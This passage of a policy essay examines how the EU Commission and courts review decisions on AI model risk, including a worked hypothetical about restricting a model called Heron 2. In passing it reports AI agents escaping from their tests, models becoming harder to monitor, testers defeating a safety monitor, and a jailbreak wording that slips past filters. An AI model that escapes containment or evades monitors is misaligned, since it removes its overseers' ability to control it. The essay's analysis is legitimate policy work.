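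Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions if they promise not to share it, even with their client. Critics who dispute a company's Risk Report have no such arrangement.

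The Commission's rules on secrecy are also stricter than those companies set for themselves. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and describe each piece of information it has removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. But the Commission keeps its own internal documents confidential, so a company may never learn that some officials on its case thought the evidence was weak. The FDA is more open on this point because it requires staff disagreements to go in the file.

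The Commission's most contested power is to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, objected to the draft of this power in *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), arguing that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not the models underneath them, and that the draft gave companies no right to be heard. The final version kept the power. The complaint about hearings now looks fairly weak, because the product-safety rules require a hearing afterwards if there is no time for one before. The complaint about legal authority is stronger, because Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a company restrict a model. A court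 may have to decide whether a procedural regulation can turn this into an emergency order.

### How closely courts examine technical judgments

Judges cannot rerun a biology test, so they need another way to tell a sound technical decision from a careless one. The leading EU case on this is the European Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). The university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The exemption was available only if no European manufacturer made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The Commission, following the advice of a group of experts, decided that one did.

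The court left the choice between microscopes to the Commission but required it to follow proper procedure. The more discretion an institution has, the more its procedural duties matter, because they are what a court can check. The institution must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, let the person affected give their views, and provide adequate reasons. The court declared the decision invalid because the Commission had failed on all three. Nothing showed that its experts knew enough about the university's field of research, the university had no chance to give its views, and the Commission's explanation was inadequate.

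*Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002, is closer to AI because it concerned a danger that nobody could measure. The Council of the EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. The court upheld the ban. It held that the EU may take precautions before a danger is certain, but not against a purely hypothetical one. It also held that an institution that rejects its experts' advice must explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific standard.

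If the scientific panel advised that Heron 2 was safe enough, the Commission could still restrict it, but would have to answer the panel's reasoning with reasoning of similar quality. A company can usually reject an outside tester's warning in a sentence, and many AI companies would find the Commission's rule hard to meet.

American courts divide the work in a similar way. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a rule that required officials licensing nuclear power stations to assume that buried waste would never leak. The nuclear regulator had openly discussed how uncertain this was, and had made other assumptions that probably overstated the danger. The justices upheld the rule unanimously, saying that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own field. Later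 that month, in *State Farm*, the same court faulted an agency for ignoring an obvious option.

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how hard it can be to separate the science from the explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency's plan limited ozone-forming pollution that drifted across state borders from 23 states, but litigation then removed 12 of those states. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court put the plan on hold because the agency had probably not explained well enough why the same limits still made sense for the remaining states. The dissenters thought the agency's method already answered that question, because it did not appear to depend on the number of states. They added that hardly anyone had clearly raised the objection while the agency was taking comments.

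A regulator restricting an AI model can expect the same dispute. Judges will probably accept its estimate of how often filters fail if it is open about the uncertainty. They are less likely to accept silence about an objection the company raised in its reply. The safest course is to answer each serious objection briefly, even when the regulator's engineers think the answer is obvious.

### The AI Office's first months

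The AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

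The Commission's public language was much stronger than these steps. On 11 September, a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from their tests.

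In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, though it may lack jurisdiction. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the question as open. The official's reading makes practical sense, since an escaped model can do damage whether or not anyone sells it. But it means a company learns that the rules applied to its test only after the test has gone wrong. A formal decision would have to explain how the company could have complied in advance.

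According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

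The AI Office has asked many questions but, as far as the public record shows, has not yet restricted a model or fined a company under these powers. The Commission must give a purpose when it requests information, but it does not have to present findings, so nobody can yet judge how well it will explain a decision on AI risk. Its reasons will depend partly on whether it can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to become able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

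Unlike a regulator, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tests models and publishes findings but does not issue binding decisions, so it doesn't need the hearings and appeals that surround a Commission decision. After its testers defeated OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI still decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A company that writes "the UK government tested this model" is describing an input to its own decision, not official approval.

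### One set of facts, two decisions

Suppose the company that makes Heron 2 wants to open the model to business customers, whom its first verdict excluded. Researchers have recently found a wording that gets half of all dangerous requests past the filters. The company blocked the wording within two days. It then tested its second check, which covers the model's answers, by turning off the new block and using the wording from 40 accounts. The second check stopped 38 accounts before they had collected ten dangerous answers, the number the company considers necessary for a weapon. The other two got all ten. The company and the Commission both have these results and those of the earlier volunteer trial.

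The core of the company's reasons might read:

> We will open Heron 2 to business customers on 4 May, with the filters and the second check on. We judge the remaining risk acceptable. None of our 60 volunteers got a usable protocol. We have blocked the new wording, and the second check would have stopped 38 of the 40 accounts that used it. An attacker would now have to find another wording and use it before we noticed. We considered checking every customer's identity, but this would take about three months, and many small clinics and schools would give up. We will close access if any account outside our tests collects ten dangerous answers.

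The Commission tests the model, gives the company ten working days to respond, and then decides:

> Under Article 93 of the AI Act, we request that the provider restrict Heron 2 in the Union to customers whose identity it has verified. Our evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk. Two of 40 accounts collected as many dangerous answers as the provider thinks a weapon requires. At that rate, a person who opens 20 accounts can expect one to succeed. The volunteers did not have the new wording, so their failure does not resolve this concern. We accept the provider's reply that it has blocked the wording, but it has no evidence that other effective wordings are rare. Warning customers would not stop a malicious one, and withdrawing the model would go further than necessary. The provider may challenge this decision in the General Court within two months. We will review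 the decision when the provider has repeated the test with new wordings.

Both sides report the evidence accurately, but the company emphasises the 38 accounts it stopped, while the Commission emphasises the two it missed. Nobody knows how many other wordings exist, and each side uses this uncertainty to support the decision it prefers.

The Commission has the better argument about the risk, because the company never explains what happens when one person opens many accounts. But the Commission's reasons don't mention the clinics and schools, which the company had presumably raised in its reply. A court could accept every figure in the decision and still ask why the Commission ignored the effects of a three-month delay. The Commission could probably fix this in one or two sentences, perhaps by saying that clinics can apply first, or that three months without the model is a small loss compared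 with the possible harm.

The formal differences also affect what a reader can do. The Commission's text includes the legal power, the company's objection, the rejected alternatives and the route to a court. The company's text has no equivalent. A doctor who thinks the company's release is reckless can write to the company or complain to the AI Office, but she has no right to a reply from the company.

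### Should companies meet public-law standards?

One reason to demand more from companies is that their decisions can harm outsiders. People who never used Heron 2 or agreed to the risk could die in an attack that it made possible. A company's own interests may not protect them, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose general access adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of an attack that costs society €100 billion. The expected harm is €5 million, so identity checks are worth having if they would cost €2 million in lost sales and other benefits. But a company with assets of €1 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most €50,000. If it considered only its own money, it would release the model without the checks, even if it agreed with the regulator about every probability.

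The other main argument is that the company judges its own case. Article 41 of the Charter requires EU institutions to act impartially, but a developer decides whether its own product is safe enough, often after promising a launch date, and then chooses which parts of its reasoning to publish. Public-law duties developed partly because people distrust unchecked power, and it isn't obvious why that distrust shouldn't extend to private companies.

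Companies can argue that most private decisions need no public justification, because a company only offers a product, while a regulator forces people to do things. A publisher, for example, doesn't hold a hearing before it prints a chemistry textbook. This argument is persuasive for ordinary software but weaker for a product whose worst effects fall on people who never chose to buy it, which is why drug companies and airlines already have to prove safety to someone else.

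A company that has to restrict a model in an emergency can reasonably object that the process is too slow, but a release can nearly always wait ten working days. Three weeks of formal replies before every small update would be excessive, though, particularly if the update repairs a filter.

Trade secrets are a good reason for a company to limit what it publishes, but it could still submit its full safety case to scrutiny by letting a few critics read it in confidence, much as outside lawyers and experts read the Commission's file.

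Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. If anyone could ask a court to annul a release because the company's reasons for it were poor, competitors and campaigners would sue over almost every model, and lawyers would write the safety case. The reasons might then become longer and less candid. Judges would also struggle to decide what an annulment meant for a model that millions of people already used. It makes more sense for a regulator with technical staff to demand better reasons and, if necessary, restrict the model, while courts review the regulator's decisions.

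The EU has evidence of what happens when private firms must explain decisions in bulk. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and the law or contract term the decision relies on, whether it involved automation, and how the user can challenge it. Online platforms other than the smallest also send their statements to a public database, which the Commission opened in September 2023.

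Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci studied the first 100 days of this system in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*. Eight large social media platforms submitted about 353 million statements, or roughly 3.5 million a day, which is too many to write by hand. The researchers found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure and purpose, and that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The form was also partly unsuitable for what the platforms had to report.

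The researchers could find inconsistencies because every platform had to answer the same questions, and because the platforms' own transparency reports were available for comparison. Fixed questions could also make AI developers' answers easier to check. If every company had to state how many tests it ran and how many it reported, outsiders could compare each company's answers with its system cards.

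AI releases are also far rarer than deleted posts. A developer makes perhaps a few dozen important release decisions a year, so it has time to write real reasons for each. The database better illustrates the risk of extending the duty too far. If a company had to justify every small update and suspended account as fully as a new model, it would probably automate those explanations, and it could start automating the explanations for important decisions too.

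The user who receives a platform's statement has another advantage over the public in an AI case. She knows what she posted, so she can tell when the stated facts are wrong, and she can complain to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. The people a badly judged AI release will harm don't know in advance who they are, so a duty to give reasons will do little for them unless somebody with access to the evidence can object on their behalf before the release. The company could appoint that person for its largest decisions and publish a reply to their main objections. The AI Office should also receive the objections directly, because the company could otherwise choose a mild critic.
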